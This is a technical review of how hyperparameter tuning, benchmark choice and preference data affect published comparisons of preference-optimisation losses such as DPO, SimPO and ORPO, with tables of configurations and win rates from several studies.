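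Rank correlations show the same pattern on the chat benchmarks. A rank correlation is 1 if two models put the configurations in the same order and −1 if the order is reversed. The correlation was 0.70 between the two smallest models and between 0.48 and 0.82 among the three largest, but negative for every pairing of a small model with a large one. Similar parameter counts did not ensure similar rankings across model families. Over all benchmarks, the correlation between Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1-8B was −0.40.

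Changing the preference data had an even larger effect. Mahadik and colleagues repeated the nine configurations from the same fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a dataset used in many of the published comparisons. The best configuration for Dolci had a regret of 0 on UltraFeedback at 0.6B, 0.25 at 1.7B, 0.67 at 4B and 1.00 at both 8B and 14B. At the two largest sizes, the best configuration moved from one corner of the grid (a learning rate of 1e-6 with β at 0.01) to the opposite corner (4e-6 with 0.04).

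The size of the datasets may matter as well as their content. One pass over UltraFeedback, the smaller dataset, takes about 470 updates, against about 2,030 for Dolci, and a higher learning rate could partly make up for the fewer updates. A best value in the corner of a grid also suggests that better values lie outside it. Whatever the reason, a paper that tunes its new loss on its own model and data but borrows DPO's settings from elsewhere may be giving DPO one of the worst configurations.

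### The score that guides the search

Even a full search can end at a poor configuration if the score used for selection predicts benchmark performance poorly. Validation loss, here the DPO loss on 1,300 preference pairs kept out of training, is an obvious candidate and takes little compute. Choosing the configuration with the lowest validation loss gave an average regret of 0.50 on the static benchmarks, 0.62 on the chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven. A regret of 0.5 is halfway between the best configuration and the worst. At 0.6B, the configuration with the lowest validation loss was the worst one for chat.

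Part of the problem is that β appears in the loss formula, so changing β changes the loss value even if the model stays the same. To remove this effect, Mahadik and colleagues ranked the learning rates separately for each β. The correlation between low validation loss and high benchmark scores still ranged from −0.67 for the 0.6B model to 0.67 for the 14B model.

Validation loss was a better guide in an earlier search, in which a program picked 20 configurations per model size to minimise that loss. The lowest-loss configuration had an average regret of 0.16 on the static benchmarks but 0.39 on chat. At 1.7B, it ranked 16th of 18 for chat. This search used differently fine-tuned starting models and wider ranges, so its regrets are not directly comparable with those above.

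The chat and static benchmarks also favour different configurations:

| Model size | Configurations tried | Best for chat (learning rate, β) | Best for static benchmarks (learning rate, β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 10 | 8e-6, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.04 |
| 1.7B | 10 | 4e-6, 0.02 | 8e-6, 0.01 |
| 4B | 18 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 2e-6, 0.01 |
| 8B | 15 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.01 |
| 14B | 17 | 4e-7, 0.01 | 4e-6, 0.02 |

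At 8B and 14B, the best learning rate for the static benchmarks is ten times the best one for chat. Rankings also differ between static benchmarks, unsurprisingly, since they test very different abilities. Their average rank correlations are between −0.10 and 0.27, depending on model size, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for the chat benchmarks. Replacing the judge model hardly changed the combined chat ranking for models of 1.7B and above, but at 0.6B the two judges' rankings were negatively correlated.

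AlpacaEval 2 was an exception on Llama 3.1-8B. The other three chat benchmarks ranked the nine configurations in much the same order, but AlpacaEval 2's ranking had a weak negative correlation with each of theirs (between −0.17 and −0.42). Mahadik and colleagues suspect the cause is its scoring method, in which the judge outputs a single token without an explanation, but they did not test this. Although the result comes from only one model and nine configurations, it matters because many papers on new losses use AlpacaEval 2 as their main benchmark, and settings chosen on it might score poorly on other benchmarks.

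Giving each loss the same number of runs doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If researchers choose one loss's configuration by its score on the benchmark they report and the other's by validation loss, the first has a large advantage.

### Close at the peak, further apart below it

Mahadik and colleagues studied only DPO, so their results don't show whether other losses are as sensitive. Ahrabian, Lin and colleagues compared three losses in an older study, *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024). They objected to the common practice of comparing the best version of a new method, found by grid search, with a baseline at default settings. They asked which loss is likely to give good results to someone who can run only a small search. Answering this for one model, Microsoft's Phi-3 Medium, took about 86,000 GPU hours.

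The three losses were DPO, SimPO and a length-normalised DPO (LN-DPO), which divides each log-ratio by the length of the response. LN-DPO averages over length as SimPO does, but keeps the reference model. In the invented pair, the log-ratios of +2 and −5 become 2/20 = 0.10 and −5/25 = −0.20, so the gap shrinks from 7 to 0.30 and β has to be much larger. Ahrabian and colleagues trained on one dataset about safety and helpfulness, tested on prompts from another, and scored the answers with a reward model.

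At their best settings, the three losses performed similarly. DPO's best model beat the starting model on 60.7% of prompts, and SimPO's on about 64%. In a direct comparison, SimPO's best model won on 51.1% of prompts and DPO's on 47.5%. SimPO's answers were 23% shorter on average.

DPO's share of wins against SimPO fell from 47.5% to 44.3% at the 75th percentile, the configuration that does better than three quarters of a loss's runs. Ahrabian and colleagues describe a sharp drop for DPO between its best and 75th-percentile configurations, but not for the other two losses. Many DPO runs never improved on the starting model.

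This is evidence that SimPO is easier to tune than DPO. Someone who trains once with a configuration picked from the grid can expect a better result with SimPO. The comparison is only weak evidence about which loss can reach the higher score, because the best models scored similarly and SimPO had the larger grid. Ahrabian and colleagues tried 24 combinations of β and γ for SimPO and five values of β for DPO, with the same choices of learning rate and number of passes over the data. If the runs were independent and the losses equally good, a search almost five times as large would raise SimPO's expected best score by more than half a standard deviation.

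A percentile does not rise with the number of runs in this way, so the comparison at the 75th percentile avoids that bias, but it does depend on the ranges searched. DPO's β went from 0.01 to 0.5, a fiftyfold range, while SimPO's β went from 1.0 to 2.5 and its γ from 0.5 to 1.6. SimPO's narrow ranges lie around values that earlier work had already found to be good. A DPO grid limited to β between 0.03 and 0.1 would probably contain fewer failures. Ahrabian and colleagues widened the ranges until the scores levelled off or became extremely variable, which makes the comparison fairer than it looks from the raw numbers. But they measured the robustness of each loss together with a particular grid, and SimPO's grid benefited from earlier tuning by SimPO's inventors.

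Even so, not all of that earlier tuning carried over. The best values of γ, from 1.0 to 1.4, agreed with the published advice. For β, Meng and colleagues suggested 2.0 to 2.5, but Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 1.0 or 1.5. They think the recommendations differ because the two training sets have responses of different lengths.

### One baseline, several published scores

Papers that train the same model with DPO report different scores, as expected if DPO's result depends this much on its settings, although tuning is only one of the reasons. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, all judged by GPT-4 Turbo, for Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on pairs built from UltraFeedback. It includes results from Yuan and colleagues, Fan and colleagues, and *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025).

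| Paper | Preference labels | Generating the test answers | DPO | SimPO | SimPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | a weaker reward model | SimPO's set-up | 40.2% | 43.8% | 3.6 |
| Yuan and colleagues | UltraFeedback, about 61,000 pairs | similar, with newer software | 40.9% | 46.0% | 5.1 |
| Sun and colleagues | ArmoRM, a stronger reward model | SimPO's settings | 46.8% | 54.3% | 7.5 |
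| Fan and colleagues | ArmoRM | SimPO's set-up | 51.9% | 55.6% | 3.7 |

DPO's score ranges from 40.2% to 51.9%. The labels probably account for much of this range, since Fan and colleagues report both extremes, and the two results differ mainly in which reward model rated the responses. When Meng and colleagues made the same change of labels for SimPO, its score rose from 44.7% to 53.7%. However, they used a β of 10 with the new labels, several times the value they had recommended before, so tuning may explain some of the 9-point gain. They also say that differences between losses shrink when the starting model is strong and the data are good.

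Some of the variation comes from the measurement. The starting model is fixed and publicly released, so its score should be the same everywhere, but Fan and colleagues report 24.0% and Sun and colleagues report 28.2%. Sun and colleagues mention that results depend on the version of the AlpacaEval software.

In the two ArmoRM rows, which are the most informative, DPO gained 27.9 points over the starting model in Fan and colleagues' results and 18.6 in Sun and colleagues'. Sun and colleagues searched three values of β and five learning rates, which is fairly thorough for this literature; Yuan and colleagues tried two of each. Sun and colleagues' lower gain could come from the responses they generated for training, the evaluation or the settings they chose, and the published numbers aren't enough to separate these causes.

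Whatever the cause, DPO's score differs by 5.1 points between the two ArmoRM rows and SimPO's by only 1.3, so SimPO's lead over this baseline is twice as large in one paper as in the other. DPO's scores vary even more for Mistral-7B-Instruct, from 20.3% in Fan and colleagues' table to 22.5% in Sun and colleagues', 26.8% in Meng and colleagues' and 35.1% in Yuan and colleagues', though the papers may not all have used the same release of the model.

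Comparing a new loss in one paper with DPO in another can therefore be misleading. HyPO, for instance, reaches 49.5% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 8.6 points above DPO in the same paper but below the 51.9% that plain DPO reaches with ArmoRM labels. Comparisons within a paper avoid differences in labels and measurement but still depend on how well its authors tuned DPO.

### Does DPO owe its own success to tuning?

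DPO's customary β of 0.1 did not come from a careful search. Rafailov and colleagues warned that light tuning might have led them to understate DPO's performance, and later results support them. Ahrabian and colleagues found that lower values gave higher but more variable scores, and settled on 0.05 as the best compromise. In Mahadik and colleagues' main experiments on Dolci, 0.01, the lowest value they tried, gave the best average over all benchmarks for every model size. A paper that fixes β at 0.1 for its DPO baseline may well be comparing its new loss with a weaker DPO than tuning would produce.

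Kyunghyun Cho writes in *Continued musing on DPO* that he has a "nagging feeling" that DPO's success has little to do with its motivation and comes from a mix of luck, randomness and hyperparameter tuning. He counts stopping training at the right moment as part of that tuning.

Cho's argument starts from the margin in DPO, which requires the model to prefer the better response by more than the reference model does. He replaces DPO's logistic function with a hinge, which is zero as soon as the model reaches that margin. Training starts from the reference model, so every pair already meets the requirement exactly and there is almost nothing to learn. He expects the original DPO loss to be close to zero at the start too.

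That last step is wrong for the logistic loss. The loss starts at 0.69 for every pair, and each pair initially has a gradient weight of 0.5, so every pair contributes to training from the first update.

A stronger part of the argument is that if the reference model gives the rejected response a higher probability than the preferred one, the trained model can satisfy DPO by narrowing the gap without reversing it. In an example from Yuan and colleagues with β at 1, the rejected response's log-probability is higher by 3 under the reference model and by 1 under the trained model. The pair's weight has already fallen to 0.12, although the trained model still ranks the two responses in the wrong order. In one of their DPO runs, the trained model gave the preferred response the higher probability in only 55.9% of the evaluation pairs.

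Cho offers no experiment on tuning or luck, and noise in the scores can't explain gains as large as DPO's. In Sun and colleagues' results, DPO raised the win rate from 28.2% to 46.8%, with a standard error of about 1.5 points on each score. Tuning explains more, since DPO helped or harmed the 4B model depending on how it was tuned. But a search can find a large gain only if some configuration produces one, and many useful training methods fail at a bad learning rate. Cho's doubts about why DPO works are therefore more convincing than the suggestion that its gains are mostly luck.

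## Was SimPO tuned more than DPO in the paper that introduced it?

The search ranges in the paper's appendix suggest that SimPO was tuned more than DPO, since they allow 48 configurations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The larger grid probably added a point or two to SimPO's scores, but it is unlikely to explain all of SimPO's lead over DPO, which was 3.8 to 6.4 points.

Meng and colleagues presented SimPO at NeurIPS 2024 and encouraged other researchers to adopt their experimental settings. In their appendix, they warn that earlier research may have underestimated the importance of careful tuning and so reported weak baselines. They say they tuned every method thoroughly to keep the comparison fair, and they published the search ranges for all nine losses, so readers can check how even the search was.

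### The listed grids

Two of the four experimental setups start from the base versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, which Meng and colleagues first fine-tuned on example answers. The other two start from the developers' instruction-tuned versions. Meng and colleagues tried the same four learning rates (3e-7, 5e-7, 6e-7 and 1e-6) for every loss, so the number of configurations in the table is four times the number of combinations of the listed loss-specific hyperparameter values. The last four columns show length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in percent. RRHF and SLiC-HF are older losses that, like CPO and ORPO, include supervised training on the preferred response.

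| Loss | Loss-specific values | Configurations | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 3 of β | 12 | 15.1 | 26.8 | 18.2 | 40.3 |
| KTO | 3 of β | 12 | 13.1 | 24.5 | 14.2 | 33.1 |
| CPO | 3 of β | 12 | 9.8 | 23.8 | 10.8 | 28.9 |
| IPO | 4 of τ | 16 | 11.8 | 20.3 | 14.4 | 35.6 |
| ORPO | 4 of λ | 16 | 14.7 | 24.5 | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| RRHF | 4 of λ | 16 | 11.6 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 31.3 |
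| R-DPO | 4 of α, 3 of β | 48 | 17.4 | 27.3 | 17.6 | 41.1 |
| SimPO | 2 of β, 6 of γ | 48 | 21.5 | 32.1 | 22.0 | 44.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 4 of λ, 4 of β | 64 | 10.9 | 24.1 | 12.3 | 26.9 |

The paper's two results tables differ on which of CPO, RRHF and SLiC-HF got which score on the Llama-3 base model. All three scores are between 10.8% and 12.3%, so the mix-up doesn't affect the comparison with DPO.

The counts come from the listed ranges, and the real number of runs could be lower or higher. Complete grids for all nine losses would take 244 training runs per setup, or 976 in total, and GPT-4 Turbo would also have to judge each model. Meng and colleagues don't say that they trained every combination. They could have avoided most of those runs by choosing the learning rate first and then varying the other values.

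On the other hand, some SimPO runs fell outside the grid. The grid lists only 2.0 and 2.5 for β, but according to a footnote, a β of 10 works better in some settings, such as Llama-3 instruct. Two values so close together are an odd starting point for a new loss with no published settings to copy. Earlier trial runs, which the grid does not count, probably narrowed the search to that range. By contrast, DPO's three β values, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, span a factor of ten.

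For SimPO, the paper gives the winning settings:

| Hyperparameter | Mistral base | Mistral instruct | Llama-3 base | Llama-3 instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 3e-7 | 5e-7 | 6e-7 | 1e-6 |
| β | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| γ | 1.6 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

The reported SimPO scores come from tuning each setup separately. Each of the four learning rates was best in one setup. The best γ was the highest listed value for one Mistral model and the lowest for the other. Both values are outside the range of 0.5 to 1.5 that Meng and colleagues recommend for all setups, so someone who followed that advice would not have found the published configuration for either model.

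### How much of the lead could come from extra tries?

The table below repeats the SimPO and DPO scores with their standard errors. These errors appear to have been calculated for the raw win rate but should be close enough here. If they are independent, the four leads are 2.2 to 4.1 times their own standard errors. Prompt noise is unlikely to produce four leads of that size in the same direction.

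Under the earlier assumptions (equally good losses and independent, normally distributed scores), extra tries alone put the best of 48 configurations an average of 0.60 standard deviations above the best of 12. The gap in points depends on the standard deviation of scores across configurations.

| Setup | SimPO (%) | DPO (%) | Lead (points) | Share explained if the spread is 2 points | Share explained if the spread is 5 points | Spread needed to explain the whole lead |
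|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral base | 21.5 ± 1.2 | 15.1 ± 1.0 | 6.4 | 19% | 47% | 10.7 |
| Mistral instruct | 32.1 ± 1.4 | 26.8 ± 1.3 | 5.3 | 23% | 57% | 8.8 |
| Llama-3 base | 22.0 ± 1.2 | 18.2 ± 1.1 | 3.8 | 32% | 79% | 6.3 |
| Llama-3 instruct | 44.7 ± 1.4 | 40.3 ± 1.4 | 4.4 | 27% | 68% | 7.3 |

The last column helps check whether a spread of 10.7 points is realistic. With that spread, the average DPO configuration on the Mistral base model would be 1.63 × 10.7 = 17.4 points below the best one, for an impossible win rate of about −2%. On Mistral instruct, the average would be about 12%, well below the 17.1% of the model before preference training. For the two Llama-3 models, the average would be slightly above the starting model, which is possible, since Ahrabian and colleagues found that many DPO runs never improved on the starting model.

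In a later experiment, Meng and colleagues trained Llama-3 instruct with SimPO at three learning rates, using preference labels from ArmoRM, the stronger reward model. The win rate was 38.8% at 4e-7, 44.6% at 5e-7 and 53.7% at 1e-6, a standard deviation of 7.5 points. Taken at face value, this spread would be enough to explain SimPO's whole lead over DPO on that model.

SimPO and DPO were tuned over the same four learning rates, so variation in scores caused by the learning rate favours neither. If the effects of the learning rate and the loss-specific hyperparameters add up, the learning rate cancels out, leaving 12 combinations of β and γ for SimPO against three values of β for DPO. The expected best of 12 draws is 0.78 standard deviations above the expected best of three. This standard deviation covers only the variation caused by the loss-specific hyperparameters, and it would have to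 be between 4.9 and 8.2 points to explain SimPO's leads.

There is little evidence on how much the extra tuning helped SimPO. Setting γ to 0 lowered SimPO's score by 4.7 points on the Mistral base model, where the best γ was 1.6, and by 1.2 points on the instruct model, where it was 0.3. Every listed value is closer to 1.6 than 0 is, so differences within the base model's grid were probably smaller than 4.7 points. A spread of 2 points along γ is a plausible guess, and would add about 1.6 points to SimPO's score. The spread could be larger, because *SimPER* (2025), which proposes a rival loss without hyperparameters, reports that SimPO's MT-Bench scores are highly sensitive to γ. But neighbouring values such as 1.2 and 1.4 probably give similar models, so trying 12 combinations helps less than 12 independent tries would. One or two points is a reasonable guess for the total effect.

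### Which score picked the winners?

Meng and colleagues say they report the best performance for each baseline, but they don't say which score they used to choose the best configuration or mention a separate set of prompts for choosing it. They searched learning rates separately for each loss because the rate strongly affects benchmark performance. They also say they relied only on automated metrics while developing a later model. They therefore most likely chose configurations using the benchmarks they reported.

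In that case, each winner's score on AlpacaEval 2 includes some luck. If all configurations were equally good and each score had an independent error of 1.4 points, the best of 48 would score about 0.8 points higher than the best of 12 by chance, on average. That is an upper estimate, since real configurations differ in quality and their errors are correlated.

Arena-Hard has different prompts from AlpacaEval 2, so good luck on AlpacaEval 2 should not carry over to it. SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was 6.2 points on the Mistral base model, 4.7 on Mistral instruct, 7.5 on the Llama-3 base model and 1.2 on Llama-3 instruct. The two 95% intervals overlap only on Llama-3 instruct. Luck with the AlpacaEval 2 prompts therefore can't be the main cause of SimPO's lead, unless Arena-Hard scores also guided the choice of configuration. However, Arena-Hard does not correct for length, and SimPO's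 answers were 25% longer than DPO's on the Llama-3 base model. If a longer search found a better configuration for SimPO, that configuration would also do well on both benchmarks.

SimPO and DPO had the same MT-Bench score in all four setups when GPT-4 was the judge. Meng and colleagues think the benchmark is too small to distinguish the methods reliably, which seems right for 80 questions scored from 1 to 10.

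### Were DPO's own ranges wide enough?

Twelve configurations can be enough if they include a good one, but the best β for DPO may have been at the edge of its list. The SimPO paper does not give DPO's best settings for the four setups, but *gemma-2-9b-it-DPO Model Card*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, gives the settings for a DPO baseline they trained later from Google's Gemma 2. That baseline used a β of 0.01, the lowest of the three listed values, with a learning rate of 5e-7. In the SimPO paper, they also observe that a smaller β can improve the AlpacaEval 2 score on the Mistral base model.

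Later work suggests the same. *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) used the same three values of β for DPO and selected 0.01 for both Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. Mahadik and colleagues also got their best overall results at 0.01, the lowest value they tried.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes pilot experiments with β at 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, in which 0.01 worked best. This makes it less likely that DPO lost much because the SimPO paper's list of β values stopped at 0.01, but doesn't rule it out. The pilot runs made three passes over the data instead of one, and they didn't test values between 0.001 and 0.01, such as 0.003 and 0.005.

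The learning rates may have been a tighter limit. *Instruction Quality Matters* selected 2e-6 for DPO on Mistral-7B, twice the highest rate that Meng and colleagues list. It also selected 2e-6 for SimPO on both models, so the limit could have lowered the score of either loss. The narrow range for SimPO's β could also have lowered its score. *Instruction Quality Matters* selected a β of 1, and Ahrabian and colleagues recommend 1.0 or 1.5, all below the range in the original paper. Wider ranges might therefore have raised both scores, and it's unclear which would have risen more.

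*Instruction Quality Matters*, a later paper, also gives SimPO a larger search space than DPO. Its ranges allow 12 configurations for DPO, but 36 for SimPO on Llama-3-8B and 30 for SimPO on Mistral-7B. The search was random, so it may have tried only some of these configurations.

The choice of sampling temperature favoured DPO. Meng and colleagues chose the temperature for the Llama-3 base model using DPO alone, and SimPO's best temperature could have been different. SimPO's lead was smallest in this setup, at 3.8 points, though nothing shows that the temperature is the reason. For the two Mistral models, they took the temperatures from existing models that other developers had trained with DPO.

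### Other losses with large grids

The methods' ranking does not follow the number of configurations tried. R-DPO has as many configurations as SimPO but scores 3.6 to 4.8 points lower. It beats DPO by at most 2.3 points and, with α = 0 left out of its grid, scores slightly below DPO on the Llama-3 base model. SLiC-HF has the largest grid and scores below DPO in every setup.

R-DPO's search covered as many configurations as SimPO's but was less useful, because even the lowest listed α, 0.05, makes a pair's initial weight depend heavily on the difference in length between its responses. When the preferred response is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, this α adds 2.5 to the argument of σ, and the pair starts training with a weight of 0.08. When the preferred response is 50 tokens shorter, the pair starts with a weight of 0.92. At α = 0.1, the weights are 0.007 and 0.993.

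Answers of several hundred tokens commonly differ in length by 50 tokens, so with α at 0.1 or more, R-DPO starts by learning almost entirely from pairs in which the shorter answer won. Three quarters of the configurations in its grid have α in that range. If those configurations were poor, R-DPO had about 12 useful ones, the same as DPO, and its modest scores are weaker evidence about the value of a large search.

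SLiC-HF has a different handicap, which is its supervised term. All four losses with such a term scored below DPO in every setup. When Meng and colleagues added one to SimPO on Llama-3 instruct with the ArmoRM labels, the win rate dropped from 53.7% to 41.4%. SLiC-HF's result shows that searching 64 configurations can't make up for a loss that suits the benchmark badly, but it doesn't show how much a longer search improves a loss that suits it well.

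DPO was tuned over 12 configurations and outscored IPO, ORPO and RRHF, which had 16 each, in all four setups. Meng and colleagues conclude that many DPO variants have no advantage over standard DPO. A badly under-tuned DPO baseline would probably not have beaten so many alternatives, unless they were under-tuned too.

### Taking SimPO apart

Removing the extra hyperparameter is a more direct test. With γ = 0, SimPO still led DPO by 1.7 points on the Mistral base model and 4.1 on Mistral instruct. The listed ranges then leave only two values of β and four learning rates, so SimPO had at most eight configurations to DPO's 12. The number of configurations tried can't explain these leads unless SimPO's β and learning rate came from the best configuration in the larger search that included γ. Meng and colleagues don't say whether they retuned β and the learning rate after setting γ to 0.

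Most of SimPO's 5.3-point lead over DPO on the instruct model remains without the extra hyperparameter, the margin γ. On the base model, most of the 6.4-point lead disappears without γ, and the rest is about the size of the standard error. Either the margin matters much more on the base model, or the other settings needed retuning after it was removed.

It is also unclear whether β was changed for the test of length averaging. Without averaging, SimPO's win rate fell to 11.9% on the base model and 19.1% on the instruct model, well below DPO. But removing the averaging also changes the scale of the rewards. For a response of 300 tokens, a β of 2 applied to the average equals a β of about 0.007 applied to the sum. The β values listed for CPO, which uses sums, are 0.01 to 0.1. If SimPO's β stayed at 2 when the averaging was removed, the rewards became hundreds of times larger, and the drop in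 win rate reflects a very bad β as well as the missing average.

Meng and colleagues later ran the reverse experiment and added SimPO's components to DPO, one at a time:

| Loss | Mistral base (%) | Mistral instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1 | 26.8 |
| DPO with length averaging | 21.0 | 21.7 |
| DPO with a constant margin γ | 15.2 | 23.0 |
| SimPO | 21.5 | 32.1 |

Length averaging adds no hyperparameter, yet on the base model it closed all but half a point of DPO's gap with SimPO. This is good evidence that SimPO's lead there comes largely from the form of its loss. Meng and colleagues attribute the improvement to a strong length bias in the base setup's preference data. In the instruct data, preferred and rejected responses have similar lengths, and averaging made DPO worse.

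On the instruct model, DPO with a margin scored 23.0%, below DPO's 26.8%. DPO is the special case γ = 0, so a search that included that value would have returned at least 26.8%, apart from noise between runs. The lower score suggests that the margin variant got a much less thorough search, or none. The same may be true of the length-averaged variant, so these experiments can't establish why SimPO did better on the instruct model.

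### Two later comparisons

With the ArmoRM labels, SimPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 53.7% on Llama-3 instruct, and DPO reached 48.2%. Meng and colleagues used a β of 10 and a γ of 3 for SimPO, both outside the original grid, and don't say whether they also widened DPO's ranges. The raw win rates were identical at 47.5%, so SimPO's whole lead comes from the correction for length, which favoured its shorter answers. The lead also depends on the learning rate. At 5e-7, half the chosen rate, SimPO scored 44.6%, below DPO's reported score.

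Increasing the learning rate from 5e-7 to 1e-6 raised SimPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by 9.1 points but lowered its accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems from 77.0% to 57.4%. The learning rate was chosen by chat scores, and a search that also used mathematics scores might have picked the lower rate.

On the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters, changing SimPO's learning rate made little difference. SimPO scored 71.7%, 72.4% and 71.0% on AlpacaEval 2 at three learning rates, and DPO scored 67.8%. SimPO's worst result was 3.2 points ahead, so its lead on this benchmark did not depend on picking the best of those three runs. On Arena-Hard, the same SimPO models scored between 58.3% and 59.1%, and DPO scored 58.9%.

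## Do newer losses still win when the tuning is controlled?

When researchers tune DPO about as carefully as other losses, many gaps between losses shrink to the size of the measurement noise. However, SimPO still clearly outperforms DPO in some setups but not others, and losses that score each response separately do worse than DPO even after a thorough hyperparameter search.

There are two ways to control the tuning. One is a matched search, in which every loss gets a comparable search over its own sensible ranges. The other is to fix the settings in advance and use the compute for repeated runs with different random seeds, but the fixed values may suit one loss and work badly for another.

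### Eight losses under a matched search

Gorbatovski and colleagues compared eight existing losses and had no new loss to promote. They fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on example answers, then trained each model for one pass over UltraFeedback with each loss. They tried at least six values of β (τ for IPO) and usually four learning rates per loss. Their experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

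DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise losses, which depend only on the difference between the two responses' scores. The other four losses are pointwise, with separate terms that raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's. They are APO-Zero (Anchored Preference Optimisation), NCA (Noise Contrastive Alignment), Cal-DPO (Calibrated DPO) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning).

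The configuration counts below come from the listed ranges for the 8B model. The other columns show win rates in percent, which are length-controlled for AlpacaEval 2.

| Loss | Type | Configurations (8B) | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | Mean of the three best, 8B | Arena-Hard, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.43 | 26.82 | 26.16 | 19.0 |
| IPO | pairwise | 18 | 11.24 | 28.18 | 27.07 | 19.1 |
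| SimPO | pairwise | 7 | 10.56 | 27.65 | 26.99 | 21.5 |
| ORPO | pairwise | 24 | 10.67 | 28.25 | 25.67 | 20.9 |
| APO-Zero | pointwise | 28 | 10.36 | 23.15 | 22.52 | 17.3 |
| NCA | pointwise | 36 | 10.33 | 23.21 | 22.51 | 15.1 |
| Cal-DPO | pointwise | 24 | 10.62 | 23.19 | 22.75 | 15.2 |
| ASFT | pointwise | 24 | 10.63 | 20.82 | 20.26 | 13.5 |

At 8B, the four pairwise losses score within 1.5 points of each other on AlpacaEval 2. Each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so these results give little reason to prefer one of the four. ORPO has the highest single score but the lowest mean over its three best configurations, because its second and third best average only 24.4%. Someone who can't tune ORPO enough to find its best configuration would probably do better with IPO.

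The pointwise losses score 5.1 points lower on average than the pairwise ones. A larger search can't explain the pairwise losses' lead, because each pointwise loss had at least 24 configurations and DPO had 18.

Gorbatovski and colleagues tested the difference between pairwise and pointwise losses by comparing all 70 ways of dividing eight losses into two groups of four. At 8B, the division into pairwise and pointwise gave the largest difference on AlpacaEval 2 (with and without length control), Arena-Hard and MT-Bench. The p-value was therefore 1/70, or 0.014, the lowest the test can produce. At 3B, the pairwise group was ahead by 0.5 points on the length-controlled win rate (p = 0.057) and level on MT-Bench. On a simpler task, summarising Reddit posts with the 3B model, seven of the eight losses had win rates between 90% and 93%, which leaves little room for differences.

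They attribute the gap to an extra task that pointwise losses give the model. In the invented pair from earlier, the log-ratios are +2 and −5. If both rise by 10, their difference is still 7 and the DPO loss stays at 0.40. But a pointwise loss that applies the logistic function to each response separately, with β = 0.1, rises from 1.07 to 1.24. Such a loss therefore also trains the model to adjust the overall level of the scores for each prompt, which uses capacity without improving the ranking. In simulations with tiny neural networks, the gap appeared at intermediate sizes and disappeared once the network was large enough to do both tasks.

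They also kept the response score fixed and changed only how the loss combined the two responses' scores. For one score, taken from a variant of DPO, they tuned the pairwise and pointwise versions over the same grid. With Qwen 2.5 14B, the pairwise version solved an average of 28.4% of problems across six mathematics benchmarks, and the pointwise version solved 27.5%. For a second score, a modified form of SimPO's, the figures were 31.6% and 29.2%. With the 7B model, the differences were only 0.2 to 0.3 points. So the form of a loss can matter when the tuning is controlled, although the advantage here goes to pairwise losses, a group that includes DPO.

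### What a missing β cost ORPO and ASFT

Gorbatovski and colleagues added a β to both ORPO and ASFT, and compared the tuned versions with the best results at β = 1, the neutral value. On the 8B model, tuning β raised the length-controlled win rate by 3.46 points for ORPO and 8.27 for ASFT. On the summarisation task, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT.

These gains are too large to be evaluation noise, so tuning the extra hyperparameter did produce better models. Searching six values of β instead of one increases the number of configurations from four to 24. With a measurement error of 0.8 points, the best of 24 equally good configurations would score only about 0.7 points higher than the best of four.

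Tuning β also changed the ranking. Without it, ORPO would have scored about 24.8% on the 8B model, 2 points below DPO, but with it ORPO scored 1.4 points above DPO. If the ORPO paper had included a tuned β in its own loss and left DPO's at a default, readers could have credited the whole change to the new loss.

A larger hyperparameter search doesn't always produce a higher score. In a separate experiment on the 8B model, Gorbatovski and colleagues compared two versions of ORPO. The original combines supervised and preference training in one stage, while the other uses only the preference term after a separate round of supervised fine-tuning. The original reached 14.8% with 24 listed configurations (three learning rates, four values of λ, and one or two passes over the data). The two-stage version reached 24.1%, close to DPO's 23.4%, with three learning rates and β fixed at 1. Some of the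 low ORPO scores in other papers may therefore come from the one-stage procedure, since tuning within that grid did not close the gap.

### How much of SimPO's lead survives?

On Llama 3.1 8B, SimPO led DPO by 0.8 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 2.5 points on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues had reported leads of 3.8 and 7.5 points on the Llama-3 base model with the same two training datasets. The comparison is rough because the model version, supervised fine-tuning and evaluation settings also changed. But one reason for the smaller lead may be that DPO was tuned over lower values of β. The best value was 0.003 on Llama 8B and 0.005 on Mistral 7B, both below the lowest value Meng and colleagues tried, 0.01. Their range for DPO probably did not go low enough, at least for models like these.

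The search on Llama 8B was not fully equal, and it appeared to disadvantage SimPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues tried seven values of β for SimPO but only one learning rate, 6e-7, and they fixed γ at half of β. However, Meng and colleagues' best configuration for the Llama-3 base model used the same learning rate and ratio, so SimPO's seven runs benefited from an earlier search that isn't included in that count. DPO's best learning rate, 1e-6, was the highest tried, so a higher one might have improved its results.

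SimPO did better on Mistral 7B, where it had the highest Arena-Hard score of the eight losses, at 22.3% (95% interval 20.5% to 24.2%). IPO had the highest length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but scored 15.9% on Arena-Hard, with an upper bound of 18.2%. SimPO also had a larger hyperparameter search, covering eight values of β and seven of γ.

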